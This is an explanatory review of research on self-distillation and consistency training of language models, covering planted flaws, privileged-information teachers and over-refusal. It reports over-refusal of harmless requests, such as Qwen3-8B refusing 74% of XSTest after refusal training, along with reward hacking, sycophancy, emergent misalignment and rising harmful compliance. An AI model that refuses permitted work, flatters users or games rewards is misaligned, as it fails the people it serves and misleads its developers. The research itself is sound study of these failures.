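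The slope was clearest in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, where the highest-scoring answers contained less reward hacking than the lowest-scoring ones. The proposition predicts suppression in this case, and reward hacking did fall, by 14.9 points on average. But the curve ran only from about 86% to 93%, too narrow a range to explain the whole drop. In an appendix, Africa and Mani interpret the same slope as a sign of amplification, the opposite of what their proposition predicts.

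Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with reward hacking as the planted flaw. With k = 1 there is nothing to select, yet misbehaviour fell about as much as with larger values, and sometimes more:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
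| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

These figures are probably relative changes, not percentage points. The starting rate in this experiment was 22.78%, which matches 41 bad responses out of 180, and nearly every entry is a whole multiple of 1/41. If so, −17.1% means seven fewer bad responses in 180, and −19.5% means eight fewer. Chance could easily produce such differences, so the experiment can't show which k is best. It also provides no evidence that selection drives the reduction.

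Africa and Mani also trained four of the models without scoring or filtering, using only each model's single greedy answer to each prompt, the text it produces by always taking the most likely next token. Reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, though by only 0.8 points. Average sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points). They conclude that training on self-generated text is enough to suppress some flaws, and that the scoring and selection steps cause the increase in sycophancy.

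The second conclusion has weaker support. Self-refinement and self-rewarding produced the largest sycophancy increases among the first five methods, and neither chooses among candidates in the main experiment. When Africa and Mani compared greedy training with each method on matching models and seeds, only multi-view consistency led to significantly more sycophancy (p = 0.042). With several comparisons, a single result at that level could be due to chance. Greedy training also used a different sampling temperature from most of the other methods.

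The pattern was similar when an independent reward model picked the best answer. Only 2 of 20 runs reduced sycophancy, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

### A shift in the training text

If selection isn't the main cause, something else about the pseudo-labels must change the model. Africa and Mani suggest that the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output. They define this shift as

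average over prompts x of KL( Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) )

where P is the flawed model's distribution of responses and Q is the distribution of pseudo-labels. Even with one candidate the shift need not be zero, because greedy decoding or a reduced temperature makes likely text more common in the labels than in the model's ordinary output. The paper reports no measurements of this quantity, so we don't know whether methods with a larger shift had larger effects.

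The explanation also doesn't establish whether a flaw should grow or shrink. By the earlier arithmetic for greedy targets, a mistake that a model makes most of the time should become more frequent, but reward hacking began at 76% on average and fell. That arithmetic assumes a single choice and the same prompts in training and testing, and neither holds here. Almost any further training may also weaken a recently planted flaw. A control group trained on an equal amount of unrelated text would test this, but the experiments don't include one.

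In a test that may be relevant, Africa and Mani replaced a quarter or half of the pseudo-labels for reward hacking with responses from other models. Labels from an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model strengthened the suppression, from −19.5% with no replacement to −39.0% when they made up half the data. Labels from the stronger 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model weakened it, from −24.9% to −2.4%. These percentages also appear to be relative changes, since the rate could not fall by 39 points from 22.78%.

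The first result is easy to understand, because the replacement labels came from a model without the flaw. The second is more surprising. Africa and Mani suggest that the larger model's text was too different from the student's own, which fits the argument by Lee and colleagues that another model's responses require a larger change in the student. But neither explanation has been tested directly, and the results don't establish that weaker teachers are generally better. Still, a stronger model's labels don't necessarily fix a flawed student.

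### Instruction tuning and size

The sycophancy result depends strongly on the type of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also learned to respond helpfully, usually through training on human ratings. Averaged over the first five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell in both, by 16.0 points in the base version and 14.9 points in the instruction-tuned version.

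Sycophancy rose by only about 4 points on average across the five smaller models. If one model rose by 19.8 points, the other four must have averaged close to zero. Most runs on those four still failed to reduce sycophancy, but the count treats a run with no change as a failure, and many of these models were probably already so sycophantic that they had little room to get worse. Developers usually self-distil safety behaviour in instruction-tuned models, so the near-zero result may be more relevant to them. Africa and Mani nevertheless advise reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing again afterwards.

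Model size also changed the results, and in one case reversed them. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, none of the ten runs reduced reward hacking, which rose by 23.0 points on average. All ten reduced emergent misalignment, by an average of 22.2 points, and nine reduced the spurious correlation, by an average of 25.5. Sycophancy fell in four runs but rose by 8.2 points on average. Each set of ten runs covers five methods applied to only two flawed models, so an accident in planting one flaw could affect half the results. Africa and Mani call these findings exploratory, but the findings are still a reason not to assume that a method tested on a small model will have the same effect on a large one.

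### Does stable misbehaviour grow and brittle misbehaviour shrink?

Africa and Mani propose that the outcome depends on how stable the flaw is. Agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works for any question, so a sycophantic model gives much the same response whatever its reasoning. Reward hacks depend on the details of each task. If a model cheats in one sample and works honestly in the next, training it to agree with itself could remove the cheating.

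To check this, they compared the pseudo-labels of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model on identical prompts, using a symmetric KL divergence. The models' labels were about ten times further apart for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing the test cases.

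This comparison measures the difference between two models, but the explanation is about how much one model varies when its prompt or sampling changes. Two honest models might also show a similar gap, because open-ended tasks allow more variety than greatest-common-divisor problems, whose solutions look alike whoever writes them.

Reward hacking and sycophancy began at almost the same average rate, 76% and 78%, but moved in opposite directions. This rules out the simpler explanation that consistency training just strengthens whatever a model does most of the time.

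Other results fit the stability explanation less well. Africa and Mani describe emergent misalignment as coherent, goal-directed misbehaviour, yet it shrank, most consistently in the larger models. The link between "ambiance" and a positive rating is a simple rule that should also be stable, but it showed no overall trend in the smaller models and weakened in the larger ones. Reward hacking grew in the larger models, and Africa and Mani suggest this is because those models cheat more coherently. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

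For a stronger test, researchers could measure stability in advance by rephrasing each test prompt several times and counting how often the same model repeats its misbehaviour, then use this to predict which flaws will grow. Until someone does that, the explanation is a plausible guess that accounts for the contrast between two flaws in small models. The results support the more modest title in the paper's ICML listing, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, better than they support a claim about entrenchment.

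In a check on emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani recalculated the results of 75 runs with different cut-offs for a misaligned response. At every cut-off, at least 96% of the runs improved, a much higher share than in the main results. The average reduction was 1.6 points when only ratings below 20 counted as misaligned, and 6.7 points when ratings below 40 did. They infer that training removed mostly borderline responses and left the worst ones in place. But the wider category includes the narrower one, so some of the difference would appear even if training removed borderline and severe responses at the same rate.

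### Harmful compliance can rise while the planted flaw shrinks

All the flawed models were also tested on StrongREJECT, which makes forbidden requests and gives higher scores to more harmful responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One appendix in the paper mistakenly treats a higher score as safer and presents the increase as restored safety, while the main text correctly treats a higher score as more harmful.

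The increase doesn't necessarily mean the models stopped refusing. A response can score near zero because it refuses or because it is useless, and narrow training on a few examples may have left the flawed models unable to write a useful answer of any kind. Consistency training might then have restored some general ability, including the ability to help with harmful requests.

Changes in the planted flaw are a poor guide to changes in the model's other behaviour. They had a weak negative correlation with changes in the StrongREJECT score (−0.23), so runs that reduced the flaw more tended to show slightly larger increases in harmful compliance. A developer who tested only for reward hacking could approve a model that had become more likely to comply with harmful requests or better at fulfilling them.

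### Why earlier work found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that the same two paired-prompt methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to their teachers, which were already sycophantic. They recorded their models' accuracy on direct questions, which would help test this explanation, but their results tables don't include it.

The methods may also have differed in practice. Irpan and colleagues used bias-augmented consistency training to teach the student the teacher's complete response. Africa and Mani describe the method the same way, but the formula in their appendix compares predictions over the overlapping ends of the two prompts. In their example, the plain prompt ends by asking for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other ends with "Is this right?" These endings share almost nothing, so this training might do little to transfer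 a correct answer even from a good teacher. Given this difference and the near-chance MMLU scores, the increases of 10.0 and 18.8 points are weak evidence about the method as other researchers use it.

### When the flawed model still has a good context to copy from

Later experiments support the idea that the teacher's behaviour in the source context matters. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) started with inoculation prompting, in which developers who must train on bad examples add an instruction to behave badly. The model then associates the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves better without it, but the instruction, or a close paraphrase, can bring the misbehaviour back.

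They therefore recorded the model's responses without the instruction and trained it to give the same responses when the instruction was present. Misalignment in the target context fell to near zero in all three categories of harm, and the effect extended to paraphrased instructions. A separate account of the experiment by Gautam and Shah covers a harder instruction, which told the model to be malicious and evil. Under that instruction, ordinary versions of the three models misbehaved 60% of the time on average. After inoculation and consistency training, the rate was between about 11% and 17%.

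The same mechanism may explain part of what Africa and Mani found. They planted emergent misalignment using only the version of each financial question in which the user says they are willing to take significant risks. The models may have given better advice when the user didn't say this, which would have given the paired-prompt methods a reasonably good teacher.

Training on a good teacher's responses can still worsen other behaviours. Gautam and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers. Fine-tuning on calm responses removed the model's expressions of frustration but made it worse at refusing jailbreaks, although the teacher had made no such mistake in the training data. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. But training on jailbreaks reduced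 sycophancy, even though the data contained no examples of it.

### Repeated self-distillation in a student project

In a small-scale course project, two Stanford University students tested what happens when each student model becomes the next teacher. They planted emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, by training it on bad medical advice. The model then answered 1,024 of the medical prompts and was trained on its own unfiltered answers, a process they repeated for ten rounds.

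One test compared a mildly flawed version of the model with a severe one, made by multiplying the effect of the bad training by five. The share of misaligned responses fell from 10.2% to 5.8% in the mild version but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% in the severe one. This resembles the theory of confirmation bias, in which the outcome depends on how far the mistake has already displaced the right answer.

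The students' explanation is based on how the model sampled its answers. At each step it could choose only from the 20 most likely tokens, and only from those that together made up 80% of the probability. Tokens outside this group never appear in the training data, so training lowers their probability. The students argue that most of the bad tokens fell outside the group in the mild version of the flaw, while in the severe version bad tokens had become likely enough to be sampled. When the model had to name guests for a dinner party, a set of dictators' names had a combined probability of 0.23% in the mild version and 1.58% in the severe one.

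The students' direct check doesn't confirm this explanation. If it were right, the restriction should have removed the dictators' names, but they still appeared in 0.51% of 50,000 samples from the mild model. The main results are also uncertain, because each rate comes from 400 responses to eight questions, and the students ran each condition once. The severe version's increase of 3.8 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if we treat all the responses as independent. The mild version's improvement is somewhat more reliable, at about 2.3 standard errors.

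## Mistakes the teacher never made: when the teacher sees more than the student

A student can make mistakes that its teacher never makes because the teacher's prompt contains something that the student's doesn't. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of doors. Opening the first door earns the player 1 point but requires a code, which the player can learn by trial and error. Three other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random each round, earns the player 2 points, and each of the other two loses the player 2 points.

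The teacher is told which door wins, so it always opens that one. A student that imitates the teacher without this information learns to pick one of the three doors at random, and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. The student would do better to learn the code, but the teacher never needs the code and so never demonstrates learning it. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two behaviours the imitation gap.

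### Why the student learns an average

Let z stand for everything the student sees, meaning its prompt and the text so far, and r for the privileged information. The teacher gives token v the probability q(v | z, r). The student gives it p(v | z), which can't depend on r. With forward KL, the student minimises

average over r of Σᵥ q(v | z, r) log( q(v | z, r) / p(v | z) )

where the average covers every r that can occur alongside the same z. The logarithm splits this into two terms. One contains only the teacher's probabilities, so the student can't change it. The other is

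−Σᵥ q̄(v | z) log p(v | z), where q̄(v | z) = average over r of q(v | z, r)

This is the cross-entropy between q̄ and p, which equals KL(q̄ ‖ p) plus a constant. It is smallest when p = q̄, so the student does best when it gives each token the teacher's average probability over everything hidden from the student. Weihs and colleagues proved this for cross-entropy, and Hossain, Kousar and Tourni proved it for the KL divergence in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

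Some loss remains even then, and further training can't remove it. It equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden information r, which measures how much r affects what the teacher writes.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example. A response is a series of coin flips, and it is correct if all the flips match. With ten flips, the untrained student succeeds once in 512 tries. The teacher is given the student's last flip in advance and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But the last flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so on average the teacher chooses heads half the time at each position. The student already does the same, so it learns nothing from the teacher.

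### One hundred prompts with the same phrase

Suppose a training set contains 100 prompts with the phrase "get past a lock", of which 80 are harmful and 20 are harmless. The teacher's prompt labels each one as harmful or harmless, so the teacher refuses the 80 and answers the 20. If the student can't tell them apart, it learns the teacher's average refusal rate and refuses each one with probability 0.8. On average, it refuses 16 of the 20 harmless prompts and fulfils 16 of the 80 harmful ones, although the teacher made neither mistake.

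| Student | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the prompts apart | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Recognises 10 of the 20 harmless prompts | 9 of 20 (44%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Tells all of them apart | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Can't tell them apart, 200 harmless prompts added | 59 of 220 (27%) | 59 of 80 (73%) |

In the second row, the student answers the 10 harmless prompts it recognises. Its refusal rate on the other 10 rises from 80% to 89% because a larger share of the prompts that look like them are now harmful. In the last row, the developer has added 200 harmless prompts with the same phrase. Over-refusal falls by two thirds, but the student now fulfils most of the harmful requests. Extra harmless examples solve the problem only if they teach the student to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

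These figures assume that the student samples its responses. If it always gives its most likely response, it refuses all 100 prompts in the first case and answers all 300 in the last.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects how often the student refuses. With reverse KL, which some of the safety methods described earlier use wholly or in part, the student averages the teacher's log-odds instead of its probabilities. If the teacher refuses harmful prompts 99% of the time and harmless ones 1% of the time, forward KL gives a refusal rate of about 79% on the original 100 prompts, and reverse KL gives 94%.

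It is unclear how often a student can't tell such prompts apart. Hossain and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem determines its solution, so a capable enough student could in principle work out what the teacher was shown. Similarly, the wording of a request usually reveals whether it is harmful. Averaging is a danger when the label depends on something outside the prompt, such as who is asking, when the label is wrong, or when the distinction is too subtle for the student to learn from the available examples. The student might also memorise the labels of its training prompts, which would bring the training loss to zero, but it would still have to guess on new prompts.

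The averaged student learns to refuse firmly four times out of five and to answer in full the fifth time, rather than to respond cautiously. A person unsure about a request might ask whose lock it is. The teacher is given the label and doesn't need to ask, so the student is never trained to ask either.

### Students that stop voicing doubt

Researchers have found a similar loss of expressed doubt in mathematics, where the hidden information is usually a worked solution and they can check the student's answers. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first measured how giving the teacher a solution changes its writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including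 "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, doubt words became rarer even relative to response length, falling from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens.

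They next fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without help, and separately on 800 written with the full solution in view. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. On MATH500, an easier test, the three figures were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. Every training response was correct, so a filter that checked answers would have kept them all.

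The aided responses were also much shorter, which may have caused some of the damage. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but penalised the ten words. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. The penalty also shortened the responses, so the result supports their explanation but does not fully separate the effect of removing doubt from that of shortening the responses.

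On-policy training had a similar effect. With a frozen teacher that saw the full solution, accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on another competition test, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised both slightly. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the harm. Moving the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each step increased the harm, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a feedback loop in which the student's growing confidence also makes the teacher more confident.

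Kim and colleagues think self-distillation improved results in earlier work on chemistry and programming because those tasks covered a narrow range of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. When they trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, its training score rose quickly while its responses became up to eight times shorter. But its accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell, and the drop was largest with the smallest training sets. A safety developer who tests only the kinds of jailbreak used in training could miss a similar decline.

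### Models trained to reason at length

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model trained on about 15,000 problems with a teacher that saw the full solution, and the model's responses during training were limited to 4,096 tokens. In the tests, each model made 16 attempts at every problem from three 30-problem competitions, with up to 38,912 tokens per attempt.

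| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

To test whether the short training responses had caused the decline, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same length limit, with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt left out the solution, and fell to 35.0% when the prompt included it.

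The damage appeared mainly when the models had room to reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did only as well or worse. The teacher wrote shorter responses when it had the solution, but it remained accurate because the solution guided it. The student learned to be brief more reliably than it learned to be accurate. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm, and so did turning off the student's thinking during training. Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% after training with thinking off, almost the same as before, but its score fell to 53.2% after training with thinking on.

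Kaur and colleagues traced the change to individual words. In one response that reached the right answer, the student began a correction with "but". The teacher that could see the answer gave that word a probability several hundred thousand times lower than the student did, so training pushed the student away from correcting itself. After training, checking words such as "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. Backtracking and hedging words fell by less than 5%, which seems small compared with the loss of accuracy. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

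### How much of the harm comes from the hidden solution

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that hidden information has reached the student. The student models began to mention a "reference solution" that was nowhere in their prompts. One calculated an answer, then questioned it because "the reference solution says" something else. These mentions became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

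Yang and colleagues explain this pattern with the averaging result. On average, the updates push the student towards the teacher's average, which is harmless. But each update also pushes the student towards one particular solution. These pushes cancel out only in expectation and don't shrink as the student approaches the average, so they eventually dominate. *CEPO* (2026) also reports that two standard forms of self-distillation with privileged information left models less accurate than before training on four of five tests.

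Other experiments have had the opposite result. Hossain and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems from the same collection that Kaur and colleagues used, and tested it on the same three competitions. Its average accuracy rose by 3 points, whereas Kaur and colleagues saw a 6-point fall. Hossain and colleagues limited how much any one token could add to the loss, stopped training after 100 steps and chose among saved versions of the model, so the harm may depend heavily on such settings.

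The contrast is even larger for Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, report a rise from 25.0% to 66.7%. The student improved even more when they gave the teacher a solution to a different problem. Its average over four mathematics tests was 35.6% before training, 59.5% after training with the correct solutions and 67.6% after training with the mismatched ones.

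A solution to another problem can't reveal the answer, so most of this gain must come from something else. Shrestha and Tessier suspect that training partly recovers reasoning habits the model already had. Their result also fits the averaging argument, since a mismatched solution gives the teacher little useful knowledge that the student lacks.

Developers may be able to check in advance whether a teacher's hidden knowledge helps. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores computed from the teacher's probabilities were higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. In competition mathematics, the scores separated correct from incorrect responses no better than chance. Five ways of training on the scores gave accuracies between 24% and 34%, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning on correct answers alone. In biology,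 with a different model and the correct answer as the hidden information, the scores separated correct from incorrect responses well, and training improved accuracy by more than a quarter. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the check takes few resources.

### Putting the context back

Once a student has absorbed the teacher's context, giving it that context again should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Context Returns* (2026), using 14 configurations across six models and five tasks. The context was a system prompt, hints for a simple game or general advice on solving mathematics problems. In 8 of the 14 configurations, restoring the context lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

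Before training, Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, scored 60.0% on medical questions without the system prompt and 73.2% with it. After training, it scored 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it, and restoring the prompt overturned 15.7% of its correct answers. In one game, that share was 41.2%. Some of the game reversals are probably due to chance, because the game-playing models sampled their moves at random, whereas the medical test always used the most likely answer.

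Averaging can't explain this, because each task had only one fixed context. The training loss never covers the student's behaviour when the context is present. The context may take effect twice, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Suppose an instruction to be careful raises a model's refusal rate on some borderline request from 20% to 70%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about nine. A student that has absorbed the instruction refuses 70% of the time without it. If the instruction still multiplies the odds by the same factor, restoring it raises the rate to 96%. An operator who keeps an old safety prompt after such training could get far more refusals than either the prompt or the training would produce alone.

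In their test most relevant to safety, Wang and colleagues had models classify posts as harmful or harmless. Restoring the context lowered accuracy by about a point or less in three models and raised it by 3.7 points in the fourth. It overturned 4.8% to 7.5% of correct answers. The models were judging other people's text, and restoring the context may have a different effect on their decisions about whether to refuse.

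Their remedy adds a second loss that trains the student to give the same response with the context as it currently gives without it. This reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. On the medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B then scored 75.3% with the prompt restored, and only 1.6% of its correct answers changed to wrong ones. In a game where the hints were still useful after training, however, the remedy cut the win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each configuration had only one training run. Using the method for refusals is risky because, if the student refuses a harmless request without the context, the second loss trains it to refuse with the context too.

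### Remedies, and what applies to safety

Several remedies limit imitation to situations where the student could plausibly do what the teacher does. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. The student imitates the teacher where the auxiliary model succeeds and learns from rewards elsewhere.

Hossain and colleagues use correct answers as a rough substitute for such a model. They found that when Qwen3-1.7B resumed one of its failed attempts partway through, it reached the right answer 77% of the time when shown the solution and 37% without it. For successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. They therefore train only on successful attempts, and show the teacher another of the student's attempts instead of the solution. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the standard method,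 but it requires eight attempts per problem.

Yang and colleagues encourage or discourage a response based on whether its final answer is correct, and use the teacher only to set how strongly to adjust each token. *DemoPSD* (2026) follows the teacher less closely where teacher and student disagree too much. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) proposes judging a teacher by how its guidance changes the student rather than by how well the teacher performs with its extra information.

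Developers can also change what the teacher sees. Robert and Qader conclude that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct it. They cite a comparison in which a larger model taught a smaller one. The student scored 63.0 on a general-knowledge test when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. They rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to reveal, although Kaur and colleagues found that the full solution did more harm.

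In safety training, a student that learns to see through a jailbreak has all the information the teacher has. The average it learns is therefore the teacher's own response, and any new mistakes must have another cause. The teacher can have more information than the student when its prompt labels the request as harmful. But such a label reveals less than a worked solution, and a capable student can often infer it, so the damage may be smaller than in mathematics.

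None of these experiments measured refusals. They leave open whether students of a label-informed teacher ask fewer clarifying questions, or whether restoring an old refusal instruction makes them refuse too much. Kim and colleagues warn that training that suppresses doubt could make models give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

A developer could test for averaging by grouping training requests that share a phrase or topic and measuring the share of each group labelled harmful. If the student's refusal rate on new harmless requests from each group rises with that share, while the teacher's stays near zero, the mistakes come from the difference between the teacher's and student's prompts, and improving the teacher would not remove them.

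## Over-refusal

Training a model to copy its own refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues measured this side effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after training it to treat disguised harmful requests like plain ones. They tested its resistance on about 3,100 jailbreak prompts from ClearHarm and WildguardTest. To test its helpfulness, they used 86 XSTest prompts, which are innocent questions in alarming words, and 105 WildJailbreak prompts, which are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

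| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Copying responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Copying activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

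Copying responses nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model refused 19 of the 86 XSTest prompts, up from 9, and about 28 of the 105 WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2. Copying activations added far fewer refusals on WildJailbreak but left more than half the ClearHarm attacks working.

The XSTest result is uncertain because there were so few harmless prompts. The 95% confidence intervals before and after copying responses overlap (83% to 95% and 69% to 86%), whereas those for WildJailbreak are far apart. The judge also made mistakes in classifying responses as refusals. Its labels matched the researchers' on 79% of 104 responses, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

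Helpfulness fell much less in Google's open Gemma models. Copying responses cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5% in Gemma 2 27B, while the share of prompts it answered fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points on both harmless sets. Part of the difference may come from how Irpan and colleagues chose which trained version of each model to report. They picked the one that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other tests, and some of the Gemini versions they passed over had lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety.

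Gemini's new refusals are unlikely to be copies of wrong refusals in the training data, because every training request came from HarmBench and was harmful. The student might still have learned a general rule of responding to disguised requests as if they were plain, and so refused WildJailbreak prompts whose plain versions the teacher would refuse. For this to explain the whole result, the original model would have to refuse about 27% of those plain versions, but it refused only 10.5% of XSTest, whose prompts are designed to provoke needless refusals.

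A simpler explanation is that every disguised request in the training data ended in a refusal, so the student learned to associate the disguise itself with refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests with proper answers would fix the problem, but their experiments don't test this.

### Refusals of political persuasion

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding harmless data. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. For example, the model should explain what the Australian Border Force did under a 2020 refugee policy, but decline to write that the force acted maliciously and deserves condemnation.

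They followed the ThinkSafe recipe, in which the model writes its own refusals under an instruction to refuse, and used the guard model WildGuard to check that each response was a refusal. With about 40,000 refusals and no harmless data, four passes through the training set had these effects:

- Refusal of political persuasion requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%.
- Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%.
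- Refusal of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

The third result suggests that much of the improvement came from refusing almost anything that looked sensitive. Without it, a developer would conclude from the first two that narrow training on politics had made the model safe in general.

The original model had very few mistakes of this kind to pass on. It refused 5 of the 250 XSTest prompts before training and 185 after. The researchers also generated about 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "shoot" in a question about video games. WildGuard classed the original model's responses to only 63 of these (0.5%) as refusals.

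The teacher had an instruction to refuse, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't report how often it would have refused harmless prompts. But it wrote refusals only for requests intended to be harmful, so any such mistakes would have stayed out of the training data unless a harmless request was mislabelled as harmful. That could have happened because the researchers checked the responses to these requests but didn't separately check that the requests were harmful.

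### How prompts disappear from the training data

Models don't always refuse when instructed to. In one version of the dataset, López-Ávila and colleagues gave the model a single attempt at each of 40,293 harmful prompts, and WildGuard detected no refusal in 8,009 of the responses (19.88%). The usual procedure discards these prompts and trains on the rest. The loss isn't visible in the finished dataset, because every remaining example contains a valid refusal.

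The missing prompts are the ones the model tended to answer even when told not to, so they may be the ones on which it most needs training. López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs. The first was to retry each failed prompt with progressively stronger instructions, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. The second was to pair each failed prompt with a generic refusal taken from another prompt.

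Adding generic refusals for the failed prompts can increase over-refusal. When the training mix also contained harmless requests answered by a larger model, the student refused 15.2% of XSTest after training on the single-attempt data and 25.2% with the generic refusals added. When the model itself answered the harmless requests, the figures were 5.2% and 4.4%. Coverage of harmful prompts therefore seems to matter less for over-refusal when the harmless data is good. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and changing the random seed moved XSTest results by up to 8 points in other runs.

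The same kind of filter can leave gaps in the harmless data. If developers keep only the harmless prompts that the model answers, the student doesn't copy the model's wrong refusals, but it also never sees correct answers to those prompts. This made little difference here, since the filter removed only 63 prompts. If a model refused every question about medication doses, though, the filter would remove the whole topic, and the student would have no correct answers to similar questions to learn from.

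### What harmless examples can repair

López-Ávila and colleagues added several kinds of harmless data and used forward KL on all of it to keep the student's token probabilities close to those of the original model. They trained on refusals with cross-entropy.

The first kind was about 5,000 general requests from SafeChain, with answers from a larger model. Replacing those answers with the target model's own, which WildGuard had confirmed were not refusals, produced the drop from 15.2% to 5.2% on XSTest. This changed both which model wrote the answers and whether they were checked for refusals, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

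The second kind came from matched pairs of political prompts, like the two about the Australian Border Force. Training on the harmless half of each pair reduced wrong refusals on 1,539 new harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. The model also refused fewer of their harmful counterparts, down from 91.9% to 87.7%. It made about 443 fewer wrong refusals and fulfilled about 64 more requests that it should have refused.

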